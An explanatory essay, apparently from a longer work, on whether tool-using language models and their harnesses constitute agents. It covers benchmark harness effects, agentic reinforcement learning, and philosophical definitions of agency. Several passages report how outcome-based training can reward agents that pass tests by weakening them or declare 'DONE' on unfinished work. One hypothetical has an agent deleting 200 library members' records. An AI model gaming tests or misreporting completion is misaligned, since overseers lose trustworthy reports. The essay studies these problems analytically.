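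The results of even a large factorial experiment apply only to the models and harnesses tested. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard way to measure how different two harnesses are, so researchers cannot choose a neutral set from which to calculate a general ratio. They also admit that the leaderboards they use to call models comparable have the same problem they criticize. To find out why a harness helps, researchers have to change one part at a time, as in the chip-design experiment that varied only what running a script returned.

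Cost is one reason such experiments are rare. The nine combinations in the first experiment cost about $216 in total. But Kapoor and colleagues estimated that running Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web alone would cost about $20,000, and they left that run out.

Disclosing the harness takes much less work. Zhang and colleagues propose publishing a "Harness Card" with every score. It would list the time and step limits, the tools, how the harness builds and shortens the context, its rules for retrying and stopping, what it logs, how it checks results and what it permits the agent to do. The card for their full harness, for example, lists a context limit of 32,000 tokens and a maximum of three attempts for a failed call. A card doesn't separate the effect of the model from that of the harness, but it lets readers see whether two scores are comparable. If each score had come with a description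 of its harness, it would have been harder to compare 99.9% with 7.8% by accident.

A model's name doesn't always identify the model either. Kapoor and colleagues found that Together AI, which hosts models, had replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version under the same name. Anyone who tested one harness before the switch and another after it would have unknowingly changed the model too.

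## Does training a model to use tools make the model itself an agent?

The comparisons of harnesses held each model's weights fixed to show what the surrounding software added. But developers also change the weights, increasingly by running a model in a loop with tools and rewarding it when the run succeeds. If the model learns through this training to plan, recover from errors and stop at the right point, perhaps it is already an agent and the harness only provides the environment in which it works.

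Sang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pipelines*, make the case that the line is fading. They write π_θ for the policy of a model with weights θ, and distinguish two ways of building an agent. In the older one, an external pipeline of prompts and code shapes the model's output into an action a:

a = f_pipeline(π_θ)

In the newer, "model-native" one, the agent's policy simply is the model's policy:

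π_agent ≡ π_θ

Some early systems left planning to a separate program, and ReAct's prompt fixed the order of thoughts, actions and observations. OpenAI's o1 then learned to plan through reinforcement learning, and o3 learned when to call tools. In MemAct, the model can also choose to call a tool that edits the context. Google's first Deep Research followed an engineered sequence of searches before writing a report, whereas OpenAI trained a version of o3 to direct the whole investigation.

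Sang and colleagues acknowledge that many engineers still describe working agents as "90% engineering, 10% intelligence". They expect scaffolding software to stay important until about 2027.

### One step or many

The change in training has a precise form. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, compare it with preference tuning, the older method in which people or a scoring program judge whole answers and training makes the preferred ones more likely. They write both as decision problems:

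| | Preference tuning | Agentic reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| State | s(0), the prompt | s(t), which changes from step to step |
| What the model receives | The whole state | o(t) = O(s(t)), part of the state |
| Action | A text | A text, or an action on the environment |
| What happens next | The episode ends | s(t+1), drawn from a distribution that depends on s(t) and a(t) |
| Reward | r(a), for the answer | R(s(t), a(t)), at the end and sometimes along the way |
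| Training maximises | The average of r(a) | The average of Σ γᵗ × R(s(t), a(t)) |

The left-hand column describes a Markov decision process with a single step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. The right-hand column describes a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which the agent receives only an observation of the state. In the library example, s(t) includes every file in the project, and o(t) might be one error message.

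The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes early success worth more than late success. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it comes with the fourth action and 0.38 if it comes with the twentieth.

In Zhang, Geng and colleagues' definition, the agent chooses an action from the current observation. That doesn't give it enough information in most partly observed environments. For example, the agent that repaired the December error also needed the edit it had made for January. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead let the choice depend on the whole history of observations and actions, which is closer to what a harness sends the model.

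The scheme sorts training problems rather than models. When DeepSeek trained R1 on mathematics, the model wrote one long answer and a program checked it. Zhang, Geng and colleagues list such checks in the one-step column, yet Sang and colleagues count R1 as a landmark in moving planning into the weights. Both descriptions are fair, because a model can learn to plan within a single answer. Training over many steps adds replies from outside the model during the run.

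### How the training works

A developer uses a harness to run the model several times on each task in a set. A program scores each run, often with just 1 for success and 0 for failure. The training program then adjusts the model's weights to make the actions in the better runs more probable.

In REINFORCE, the oldest of these methods, the adjustment is proportional to the average over runs of

(R − b) × ∇ log P(run)

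Here R is the run's score, b is a baseline such as the usual score, and ∇ log P(run) is the direction in which to move the weights to make that run more likely. Only the model's factors in the probability of a run depend on the weights, so training changes what the model tends to write but not how the tools behave.

GRPO, a widely used successor, takes its baseline from the other runs on the same task. In the form that Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models*, give, a run with score r gets the advantage

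A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model attempts the library repair four times and succeeds once. The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The successful run gets an advantage of 1.73, and each of the others gets −0.58. Every token in a run gets that run's advantage. If a failed run began by sensibly reading dates.py, that step becomes a little less likely, unless other runs outweigh it. If all four runs fail, every score equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the task.

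This last case limits what the training can discover. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration*, Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues (2026) gave an untrained model 2,048 attempts at each problem in a coding environment, and it solved 69% of the problems at least once. The best of the ordinary training methods raised the single-attempt success rate to only 64%. They then had the model write a short strategy before each action, and sampled the strategy more randomly than the rest of the output. This version reached 73%, so it must have solved some problems that the original model never had in its 2,048 attempts.

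Zhu, Jin and colleagues are more optimistic about ordinary training when a task takes many turns. On four benchmarks, the trained model outperformed the original however many attempts they gave both. They suggest that training strings together actions the original model already had a reasonable chance of choosing. For example, if a task takes 20 right actions and the model picks each with probability 0.5, it completes the task about once in a million attempts. If training raises that probability to 0.9, the model succeeds 12% of the time without learning any new action.

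Their direct evidence for this explanation is weaker. Under the original model, the trained model's individual actions were about as plausible as the original's own, but whole successful runs were far more probable under the trained model. Only the second measurement includes the reasoning between actions, so a change in how the model words its reasoning could account for part of the gap.

Rewarding only the end of a run can also make the individual steps worse. On DeepCoder-MT, a set of coding tasks with several turns, the score for whole runs rose by 0.331 during training while the average quality of single steps fell by 0.097. If a run passes the tests by weakening them and the scorer doesn't check for this, training makes its actions more likely, just as it would for an honest success. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* warns that strong training on outcomes increases the pressure toward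 such tricks and weakens the model's reliance on the human procedures it first learned from text.

### What has moved into the weights

There is fairly direct evidence that training improves a model's ability to recover from errors. Zhu, Jin and colleagues inserted a wrong action into a run, then had the original and trained versions of Qwen3-4B continue from the same point. In FrozenLake, a game about crossing a frozen lake without falling through a hole, the trained model succeeded 51.3% of the time and the original 38.6%. On DeepCoder-MT, the figures were 38.5% and 22.9%. Because both models started from the same state, the gain must come from the trained model's weights.

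The trained model had learned to get out of trouble, but not to avoid it. At ordinary points in a run, it chose the better action in only 46.8% of cases on DeepCoder-MT and 42.8% in FrozenLake. Getting out of trouble takes turns, so when the experimenters cut the number of turns, the model's overall advantage shrank, and on some tasks it reversed. Varying the turn limit during training reduced the problem.

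Other training methods also improve recovery. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) turns a model's own failed tool calls into new practice cases. This raised the recovery rate of Qwen3-8B by 5.7 percentage points and its overall accuracy from 42.75% to 46.75%. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model learned without reinforcement learning, by imitating 8,577 verified recoveries. The share of office-style computer tasks it completed in at least one of three attempts rose from 9.2% to 24.5%. Training on the same amount of text from runs that had gone well helped much less, which suggests that the model learned something about recovering as well as about the software.

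The evidence on planning is indirect. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept a harness's basic loop fixed and switched other parts on and off. One part prompted the model for a plan, stored it and put it back into the context at every turn. Weaker models solved more tasks with planning on, largely because their runs lasted long enough to reach an edit. Stronger models solved about as many tasks either way, and the plan mainly saved money by cutting repeated checks after the edit.

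The stronger models seem to do for themselves what the harness did for the weaker ones. But the study compared models of different sizes and makes rather than one model before and after training, so it can't show that training on outcomes moved planning into the weights. The model also wrote the plan in both cases, and the harness only stored it.

Context management has moved partly from the harness into the model. Early harnesses summarised the history whenever it passed a fixed length. *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (2025) introduces a method that uses reinforcement learning to train the model to complete a side task and then condense it to what later decisions need. Agents trained this way matched or beat others with larger context windows. *Continuous Context Management* (2026) reports that frontier models can prune their own context without special training, though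 most of them then do worse on the task.

Harnesses are still useful here. Fan and colleagues found that automatic trimming helped most when the context window was small, mainly by keeping runs from overflowing it. They also gave models a tool for retrieving what the harness had removed, but the models rarely used it and it didn't improve accuracy.

Training has moved the decision to stop into the model less than it has moved other decisions. *CaRT* (2025) describes training a model to judge when it has gathered enough information, using its chance of success at each point as the signal. *ESTAR* (2026) applies a similar idea within a single chain of reasoning. The model earns more reward for stopping at the earliest point that still gives the right answer, but a separate classifier has to agree before the reasoning ends. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) argues for keeping the final decision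 outside the model, because a model can write "DONE" whether or not the work is finished. In its design, the agent submits evidence that the task is complete, and an ordinary program checks it.

### The mouse on the ice

Deciding whether a model with these habits is an agent still requires a definition that can apply to a policy as well as to a running system. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A stone that happens to fit a pipe reduces the flow of water, but it isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

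Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so it goes where it meant to with probability p = 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.30. So it should go right.

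If q is changed to 0.1, the cheese is usually on the left. Choosing right then gives a 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30 chance of finding the cheese, so the mouse should go left. Changing p to 0.25 instead of changing q has the same effect, because the mouse then usually slips the wrong way. A mouse passes the test if it learns of the change and switches sides. A clockwork mouse that always turns right fails, even though it gets just as much cheese in the original set-up.

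The same kind of experiment can show the mouse's goal. Suppose the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese.

Jamming the thermometer tests whether observations change the next action, whereas Kenton and colleagues ask whether the rule for choosing actions would change if the actions worked differently. The heated room's controller has feedback but doesn't adapt its rule. If the heater were replaced with a cooler, the controller would still turn its setting up as the room got colder, which would make the room colder still.

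The designers of a thermostat would have built it differently if they had known it would control a cooler instead of a heater. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat as an agent only when it is considered together with the process that created it. They treat reinforcement learning the same way. The training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy is frozen and generally won't adapt.

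### Two kinds of training under the causal test

Applying the definition to language models takes a further step. A text editor might have two commands, "save", which keeps a change, and "revert", which discards it. Someone could swap their effects without changing their names.

When a model is trained only to predict text, the training program compares its predictions with existing text, and nobody runs the commands it predicts. If the text stays the same, the swap doesn't affect the weights. In practice, people would notice the swap and write new manuals, and training on those would produce different weights. But in that case the people have adapted to the commands, and the model has copied what they wrote. The training program alone therefore isn't an agent with respect to the editor, though a larger process that includes the writers may be.

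If a model is trained on outcomes and the swap is in place before training starts, runs that call "revert" keep their changes and score 1, while runs that call "save" lose them and score 0. Training therefore makes "revert" more likely, without a new manual or anyone noticing the swap. The training process itself responds to what the actions do, so it passes the test.

| | Effects swapped before training | Effects swapped after training |
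|---|---|---|
| Trained to predict text | Same weights, unless the text changes | Same weights |
| Trained on outcomes | Different weights | Same weights |

The two kinds of training differ only in the first column. Once training ends, both models are fixed functions, so even the weights of the model trained on outcomes no longer change.

Kenton and colleagues stress that the answer also depends on what the description includes. If the prediction counts as the action and its score as the result, then training on text also adapts the model to the results of its actions, since rewarding wrong predictions would teach it to make them. Under this narrow description, the model is an agent whose environment consists of scores.

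A language model also complicates the second column. Kenton and colleagues let their mouse learn about the ice over repeated trials, and a running model can do something similar within its context. Suppose the trained model calls "save" with probability 0.99, and the next observation shows that the change has vanished. With that result in the context, the model might give "revert" a probability of 0.8. The function from contexts to probabilities hasn't changed, but the system now behaves differently towards the same editor because its context includes what happened when it saved.

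Whether that counts as adapting the policy depends on whether the policy is the function in the weights, which has not changed, or the way the running system uses the editor, which has. The change in the system's behavior needed a harness to return the result. A model trained only on text might adapt in the same way. To find out, one could swap the commands and count how often each system picks the right one on its first, fifth and tenth try, with and without the results. The recovery experiment by Zhu, Jin and colleagues is close to this test, but in it the model took a wrong action in an environment that had not changed.

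### Weights that nobody runs

Weights do nothing by themselves, which is the simplest objection to the idea that they contain an agent. They are numbers in a file, and a file doesn't open a project or run a test. In *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses*, Pan and colleagues define a model as a "callable learned function", which is a good description because a function computes only when something else calls it.

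A model trained to use tools is arguably still an agent when it isn't running, just as a chess player is still a chess player while asleep. People often describe things by what they would do in the right conditions, as when they call a glass fragile before anyone drops it. Training on outcomes gives a model dispositions of this kind. The experiments on recovery measured one of them, and it would be odd to say that the model loses it whenever the computer is off.

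Training gives a model a disposition to act in a feedback loop, but someone still has to supply the loop. Without a program to carry out its tool calls, a model trained to recover from failed tests never sees a test fail. The loop also has to allow enough turns. In the experiments, the trained model lost much or all of its lead when it had too few.

Another reply concerns the equation π_agent ≡ π_θ. The division between model and runtime, which *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* describes, exists whenever the system runs, however its model learned. If h is everything that has happened in the environment so far and c is the rule by which the harness builds the context, then the probability of proposing an action a is

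π_agent(a | h) = π_θ(a | c(h))

The two policies are the same only if c passes everything on unchanged. Otherwise, changing the harness can changes the agent's policy even when the weights stay the same, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 games. A permission rule can make the policies differ further, because when the harness blocks an edit, the agent doesn't carry out the action the model selected.

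Sang and colleagues could reply that they are describing a trend, and that c matters less as models learn to manage their own context. That is plausible, and the experiments on folding are consistent with it. But the harness would still have to run the tools and return their results.

### One policy, many agents

Researchers in reinforcement learning have long called the thing they train an agent, so it is not a mistake to call a model trained to use tools an agent. In this sense, "agent" means the trained policy, and the term suits questions about what training has made a system likely to do across many tasks and harnesses. Questions about what a system is doing now, including which files it is acting on and what information it is using, are about a running system.

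One trained model can run in many agents. Suppose 1,000 libraries each use the same model to maintain their lending software. There is one trained policy, but there are 1,000 running agents, each with its own history, permissions and environment. If one library's agent moves the due dates twice because its harness sent an old test result, nothing is wrong with the policy, and the other 999 agents are fine. But if the model has learned from its rewards to weaken tests it can't pass, any of the 1,000 agents may do that where its harness allows it, and fixing one library's software won't change what the model tends to choose in the others.

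Training a model to use tools doesn't make its weights an agent in the engineering sense, but it does change what kind of agent they will be part of. Kenton and colleagues add that some of an agent's apparent purpose may lie in the process that made it. When a frozen model keeps trying to make tests pass, it does so partly because the tests are failing in the current run and partly because passing tests earned a reward in thousands of earlier runs.

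## Is a feedback loop enough for agency?

The engineering definition seems to count a thermostat as an agent, even though its goal comes from whoever built it or set its dial. Critics think this is reason enough to reject the definition.

One can accept that a thermostat is an agent, as Franklin and Graesser did. In this sense, calling it an agent only means that the results of its actions affect what it does next, which is true. It is harder to defend the claim that a thermostat "pursues a task". A stone that rolls downhill ends up at the bottom, but we don't think it was trying to get there. In 1950, a philosopher and two founders of cybernetics argued about what makes an end state a goal.

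### The exchange of 1950

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, attacked the definition of purposeful behaviour that Rosenblueth and colleagues gave in 1943, which relied on an object's reaching a definite relation to something else. Their essay had used clocks and roulette wheels as examples of machines without a purpose. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, a history of attempts to explain purpose by comparison with machines, recounts two of Taylor's cases in which these machines become purposeful under the definition. A clock does so if it breaks down at exactly midnight on 1 January, because it has then reached a definite relation to a moment in time. A roulette wheel does so once somebody adds a weight to it.

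Taylor is right about these cases, but they don't affect the essay's narrower class of behaviour, in which the remaining error controls what the system does. A thermostat turns up the heater if someone opens a window, while the hands of a stopped clock stay wherever someone moves them.

Taylor's account of feedback is weaker. It describes a mechanism whose effects "enter as causal factors on its behavior". In *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990), von Glasersfeld accepts many of Taylor's other objections but replies that this account leaves out the reference value, the internal setting with which the mechanism compares its reading. A reading of 18 degrees turns the heater up if the dial is at 20 and down if the dial is at 16, so the effect alone doesn't determine the next action. Taylor also restates negative feedback as effects that act back on an object to oppose whatever it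 is doing, a description that also fits friction on a sliding box, which has no target.

A compass needle is a harder case, because it swings back to north whenever someone pushes it aside. Von Glasersfeld finds the example misleading, since the outside magnetic field completely determines where the needle rests. But he quotes Rosenblueth and Wiener's concession that it seems "desirable" to regard the needle's motion as purposeful, even though they class it as passive. That concession conflicts with the 1943 scheme, in which only active behaviour could be purposeful. The engineering definition excludes the needle more simply, because the needle doesn't change anything outside itself and then observe the result.

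Rosenblueth and Wiener made the concession in *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, their reply to Taylor, where they complained that he objected to nearly everything in the earlier essay. They held that an observer must be able to recognise purpose from the act, without studying or speculating about the structure of the thing that acts. Their most vivid example, quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, is a car that follows a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it makes to the analysis whether a human drives the car or sensors and mechanical controls guide it.

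It makes very little difference to the man on the road. He should expect the car to turn when he turns, and get behind a wall. Rosenblueth and Wiener have the better argument when it comes to predicting the car.

Their principle has trouble explaining a search for something that doesn't exist. In 1918 the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry discussed a person hunting for a pin, and Nahas notes that Taylor raised the same problem against cybernetics. The person can go on hunting even if there is no pin, so signals from the pin can't be guiding the search. Von Glasersfeld answers that the goal is a reference inside the system, not something in the world or in the future. This answer works, but it makes purpose depend on something inside the acting object, which Rosenblueth and Wiener had wanted to avoid. They could still try to infer the reference from behaviour by hiding different objects and seeing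 which one ends the search.

They have more difficulty saying whose goal it is. Von Glasersfeld grants that the user always sets the reference of a device such as a thermostat. Nahas argues that the cybernetic account cannot distinguish a thing's own purpose from one that its maker or user gives it. He cites the philosopher Hans Jonas, who complained that the account confuses serving a purpose with carrying one out. In a rejoinder the same year, Taylor tied purpose to the agent's own desires and beliefs. That excludes the thermostat, but it requires an explanation of which things can have desires.

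Perry had used a different test, arguing that thermostats adjust but don't choose means to an end. In his account, choosing means requires one impulse that defines success and others that supply particular actions, which the animal keeps or drops depending on whether they work. A thermostat has only one kind of action, which it turns up or down. The coding agent that repaired the library's lending program kept its aim and wrote a second edit when the first wasn't enough. Its behaviour therefore has at least the structure Perry required, though this doesn't settle whether the aim was its own.

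### Three stricter conditions

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, think a language model falls well short of being an agent. They start from embodied theories of mind, which treat thinking as something that living bodies do in their surroundings, and set three conditions for autonomous agency:

- Individuality: the system is the product of its own activity.
- Normativity: the system generates its own norms or goals.
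- Interactional asymmetry: the system is the origin and sustained source of its interaction with the environment.

A bacterium can illustrate all three. It builds and repairs its own membrane. Sugar is good for it because it would fall apart without food. And it swims towards the sugar under its own power.

Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that language models fail the first two conditions and partly fail the third. The other verdicts in this table come from applying the same conditions to a thermostat and a coding agent.

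| Condition | Thermostat | Bare model | Tool-using agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuality | No | No | No, but its own activity now affects it |
| Normativity | No | No | No, apart from subgoals |
| Interactional asymmetry | Partly | Partly | Mostly |

Training produced the bare model's weights, and nothing the model writes changes them. Barandiaran and Almendros stress that such a model is not even directly affected by its own activity. Once a harness puts the model in a loop, the running system is affected by its activity, because later steps depend on earlier edits, errors and saved notes. But a system can be affected by its activity without being produced by it. The coding agent doesn't make its chips or its electricity. A bacterium dies if it stops working, but the agent's files are unchanged if nobody runs it for a month.

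An agent that earned money, rented its own servers and repaired its own harness would come closer to meeting this condition. Depending on people for its hardware can't by itself disqualify it, since people depend on others for food. A better reason to say it falls short is that its weights would stay as training left them, whereas a living body constantly rebuilds even the parts that do the rebuilding.

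The feedback loop makes little difference to normativity. The coding agent can set itself subgoals, such as fixing the January error first, but the user supplied the main goal and the developers trained it to pursue goals of that kind. Nothing happens to the agent if the tests keep failing. The run in the library example ended when the agent succeeded, whereas a bacterium that succeeds goes on living.

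The third verdict changes the most. A bare model runs only when something calls it, though once started it largely determines the course of a long answer. A coding agent may work for hours after one sentence from a user, deciding which files to open and which commands to run, so it sustains the interaction but usually doesn't start it. If a timer started the agent every morning, no user would be needed, but the agent still wouldn't be starting the interaction itself.

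So the loop helps a system meet the condition that is easiest for machines, but a more capable model in the same loop would do no better on the other two. The account therefore gives a firm answer to the thermostat objection, but for the same reason it can't distinguish an agent that repairs large programs from one that can barely open a file.

Barandiaran and Almendros warn that dismissing language models as mere statistics makes people overlook what the models can do. They call ChatGPT an "interlocutor automaton" and a "library-that-talks". They also think that people and models together can produce a new form of agency, which they call "midtended", where the model helps to form an intention as well as carry it out. An example might be someone who accepts a suggested ending to a sentence before deciding what to say.

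### Goals that come from a prompt

*Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (Gardner and Baulin, 2025) uses a similar standard to define its terms. "Agential" systems are fully autonomous and produce and maintain themselves; only organisms currently qualify. "Agentic" systems are AI systems that give the impression of autonomous, goal-directed behaviour, including agents built from language models. Tools that don't give this impression are "non-agentic".

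Separate words for organisms and coding agents are useful, but an impression of agency depends on the observer. The same program could seem agentic to a new user but not to the programmer who wrote it. Whether a failed test changes the program's next edit is a fact about the program, regardless of either person's impression.

Gardner and Baulin also report the criticism that systems based on language models have no goals independent of the prompts they receive. This is broadly true of the coding agents in this account, whose runs begin with a user's request. But whether a system pursues a goal doesn't depend on where the goal came from. An employee who repairs the lending program because a manager asked is still pursuing a goal.

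A critic can answer that the employee also has reasons of her own, such as needing her wages or liking the library. She could decide the request was foolish and go home. The agent may refuse a request too, but its developers trained it to refuse certain kinds of request. This difference matters for normativity, but it doesn't make the agent's repair any less goal-directed.

They also argue that words such as "belief" and "goal" add nothing precise, because a model is really just manipulating tensors, which are large arrays of numbers. Millière and Buckner (2024) had already answered arguments of this type in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. They use the term "Re-description Fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that describing a model as next-token prediction or matrix multiplication settles what it can do. One could also accurately describe a brain as cells exchanging charged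 particles, but that wouldn't tell us what the person wants.

This doesn't show that models have goals. Millière and Buckner think such questions need evidence about causes, not just evidence that a network contains certain information. If someone throws block letters that spell a word into a pond, a good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't represent the word. To show that a pattern in a network is a goal, researchers would have to change the pattern and see whether the agent then pursued something else. Jamming the thermometer is the same kind of experiment, done on the system's input instead of its internals.

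### Agents that don't resemble people

Other philosophers doubt that humans are the right standard. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) object that a definition requiring intentions, beliefs and desires excludes most animals as well as machines. They also reject the idea that agency is only a matter of degree, because people treat agents differently from other things. For example, someone whose cat likes pushing things off tables stops leaving mugs there.

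For them, an agent is a system that things can be "up to". It can be up to the cat whether it scratches the couch, but not whether it sheds hair. What is up to an agent always depends on three factors:

- its accessible history, meaning what it has learned and achieved as an individual
- its adaptive repertoire, meaning the ways in which it can act
- its external environment

The agent's actions and goals change these factors in turn. A Mars rover doesn't qualify as an agent because people prescribe what it does. Neither does a single-celled organism, since its reaction to light seems to depend entirely on what kind of organism it is rather than on anything it has learned. Gardner and Baulin's agential class includes that organism, so even critics of loose definitions disagree about whether the simplest living things are agents.

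Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil concluded in 2024 that the language models of the time were not yet agents. They thought one could perhaps build an agent by combining Coscientist, a system for scientific research, with the design of the characters in Smallville, a simulated town. Each Smallville character keeps a long record of its experiences and uses it to plan its days.

A coding agent with saved notes meets part of this standard. Suppose two libraries run the same model in the same harness, but only one agent has noted that a certain test fails at random. The two agents will respond differently when that test fails because their experience differs. It's less clear that a coding agent's goals change with its experience, since its main goal usually stays what the user typed. A feedback loop alone doesn't meet the standard, because its results also have to build up into a history that belongs to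 the individual system.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, go further and argue that the Smallville characters can have beliefs and desires. The software stores sentences about what each character has seen, wants and plans, and the model uses them to choose what the character does. One character, whose initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, met every resident of the town, invited them and asked what activities they would like. Their answers shaped the party.

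Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini rely on existing theories of the mind. On one common view, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. On another, a system has beliefs and desires if its behaviour can be understood as rational given those beliefs and desires. The party planner seems to qualify on both views, since its conversations are hard to explain without mentioning the party. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that it qualifies on almost all the theories they consider, including some that require representations inside the system.

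The sentence "You desire a party" counts as a desire because of what the software does with it, even though anyone can type it into a file. One can check this by changing "party" to "hike" and seeing whether the character starts inviting people on a hike, since the sentence is only a label if the character behaves as before.

Some versions of these theories are too permissive. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note that a thermometer might have beliefs on the crudest version of the second view. The philosopher Daniel Dennett avoids this by attributing beliefs to a system only when doing so explains it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. A thermostat fails this test, as does the light switch that Wooldridge and Jennings discussed, because a simpler explanation is available.

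Other theories exclude more systems. Schwitzgebel holds that believing something partly consists in being disposed to have certain conscious experiences, so a system without experiences could be at most a borderline case of a believer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that most theories of belief have no such requirement.

The goal of holding the party came from a backstory the character was given. The character could still have a desire, since that doesn't depend on who wrote the goal, but it would fail Barandiaran and Almendros's normativity condition.

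### Reading a machine as solving a problem

Dennett's requirement doesn't specify when one explanation is better than another. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) look for a criterion that one can check mathematically, given full knowledge of a system's internal workings. A POMDP is a decision problem in which part of the true state is hidden, as in the training of tool-using models.

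Their system is a machine with inputs, an internal state and outputs that depend only on that state. An interpretation assigns a belief to each internal state, in the form of probabilities for the possible hidden states. It has to pass two checks:

1. When an input arrives, the machine must move to a state that stands for the belief Bayes' rule gives.
2. The output must be the best action for the chosen goal, given that belief.

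An agent, in their sense, is the machine together with an interpretation that passes.

Suppose there is food behind either a left or a right door, with equal chances, and the machine receives hints that are right 80% of the time. It keeps a count k that starts at zero, goes up by one with each hint of "left" and goes down by one with each hint of "right". It picks the left door if k is zero or more and the right door otherwise. Each "left" multiplies the odds of food on the left by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so we can read the count as the belief

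P(food on the left) = 4ᵏ / (1 + 4ᵏ)

At k = 1 this is 0.8, and at k = 2 it is about 0.94. If a hint of "right" arrives at k = 1, Bayes' rule gives

(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5

which is the belief at k = 0, where the count has just moved. The machine passes the first check. It also picks the more probable door, or either one when they are equal, so it passes the second if the goal is to find the food.

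Suppose the counter can't go above 2. After a third "left" in a row, the belief should be about 0.985, but a count of 2 still stands for 0.94. The machine fails under this interpretation even though it picks the right door. Biehl and Virgo acknowledge that they require exact updating and leave out approximate reasoning. A coding agent makes mistakes in both its conclusions and its actions, so it would fail under the natural reading of its task.

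Trivial problems also make the requirement too easy to satisfy. If a problem has the same reward whatever happens, every action is optimal, and if it has only one possible hidden state, the machine's belief never has to change. Any machine of this type, including a thermostat, therefore solves a problem with both features. It makes more sense to ask which problems a machine can be solving, and whether any of them is interesting.

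Even an interesting interpretation of a system as an agent may not be unique. Suppose we interpret the door machine as believing that hints are right only 20% of the time. Each "left" hint should then make it think food on the left is less likely, but it still picks the left door. This behaviour is optimal if its goal is to avoid the food. We can therefore interpret the same machine as wanting food and trusting the hints, or as avoiding food and distrusting them. Biehl and Virgo can allow both because they count the interpretation as part of the agent.

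In their account, agency also doesn't depend on an actual feedback loop. Whether an interpretation passes depends only on the machine, so disconnecting its outputs from the world makes no difference. The machine may have a completely wrong model of its surroundings, as long as it reasons consistently from that model. How the machine was made doesn't matter either, though it does in the test by Kenton and colleagues.

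Biehl and Virgo present this as an example of a formal definition and accept that other notions of agency are possible. Their definition shows that "acts as if it has beliefs and goals" can be made exact, but also that the exact version implies less about a system than people might expect.

### What people want to know when they ask

Suppose a library's AI agent deletes the records of 200 members while tidying a database. People may have different reasons for asking whether it is really an agent, and the facts they need depend on the reason.

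To predict what the system will do next, a programmer needs to know which results it is trying to bring about. This would help them judge, for example, whether it would have looked for another way if a permission error had blocked the first deletion. Describing a system in terms of beliefs and desires is useful when it gives better predictions than the alternatives, as it does for the party planner but not for the thermostat. Either reading of the door machine is acceptable because both predict the same choices.

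An engineer who wants to prevent another deletion has to trace the feedback loop. The agent may have received an out-of-date list of members, or the harness may have reported success before anyone checked the backup. It helps here that the engineering definition includes thermostats, because a jammed thermometer and an out-of-date list cause the same kind of failure. The engineer doesn't need to know whether the agent produces and maintains itself.

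Responsibility depends more on who set the goal, who granted the permissions and who could have foreseen the result than on whether the system counts as an agent. In Rosenblueth and Wiener's example, a car chases a man on a road. He should run whether a person or a guidance system is steering, but a court would want to know whether someone was driving, or who built the guidance system and sent the car after him. Predicting the car's behavior therefore doesn't settle who is responsible. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil connect agency with trust and say that systems with only some agent-like qualities still need fail-safes. But banks also put fail-safes around their employees, who are agents, so calling a system an agent is no reason to remove its fail-safes.

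Moral status raises the question of whether things can go well or badly for the system itself. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents may have wellbeing, partly because on some theories a person's life goes better when their desires are satisfied. They don't claim to have proved this, and many people will dispute their argument that wellbeing doesn't require consciousness. The two readings of the door machine are not interchangeable here, because finding the food would satisfy the desire in one reading and frustrate the desire in the other.

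Being alive doesn't settle the matter either. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that growth is in some sense good for a plant, but they don't think it follows that plants have wellbeing. Skill at long tasks also doesn't settle it. A newborn baby can't carry out a plan, but how people treat the baby plainly matters.

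## Should tests and rules apply to the model or to the running system?

Before a library lets an AI agent change its database, someone should test the agent. A tester could send the model several thousand prompts and grade each reply, or give the whole agent a copy of the database and watch what it does for an afternoon. Grading replies is cheaper and easier to repeat, and it suits a chatbot whose answers a person reads before acting on them. It is less clear how much a tester can learn this way about a system that acts on its own output.

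### Same score, different conduct

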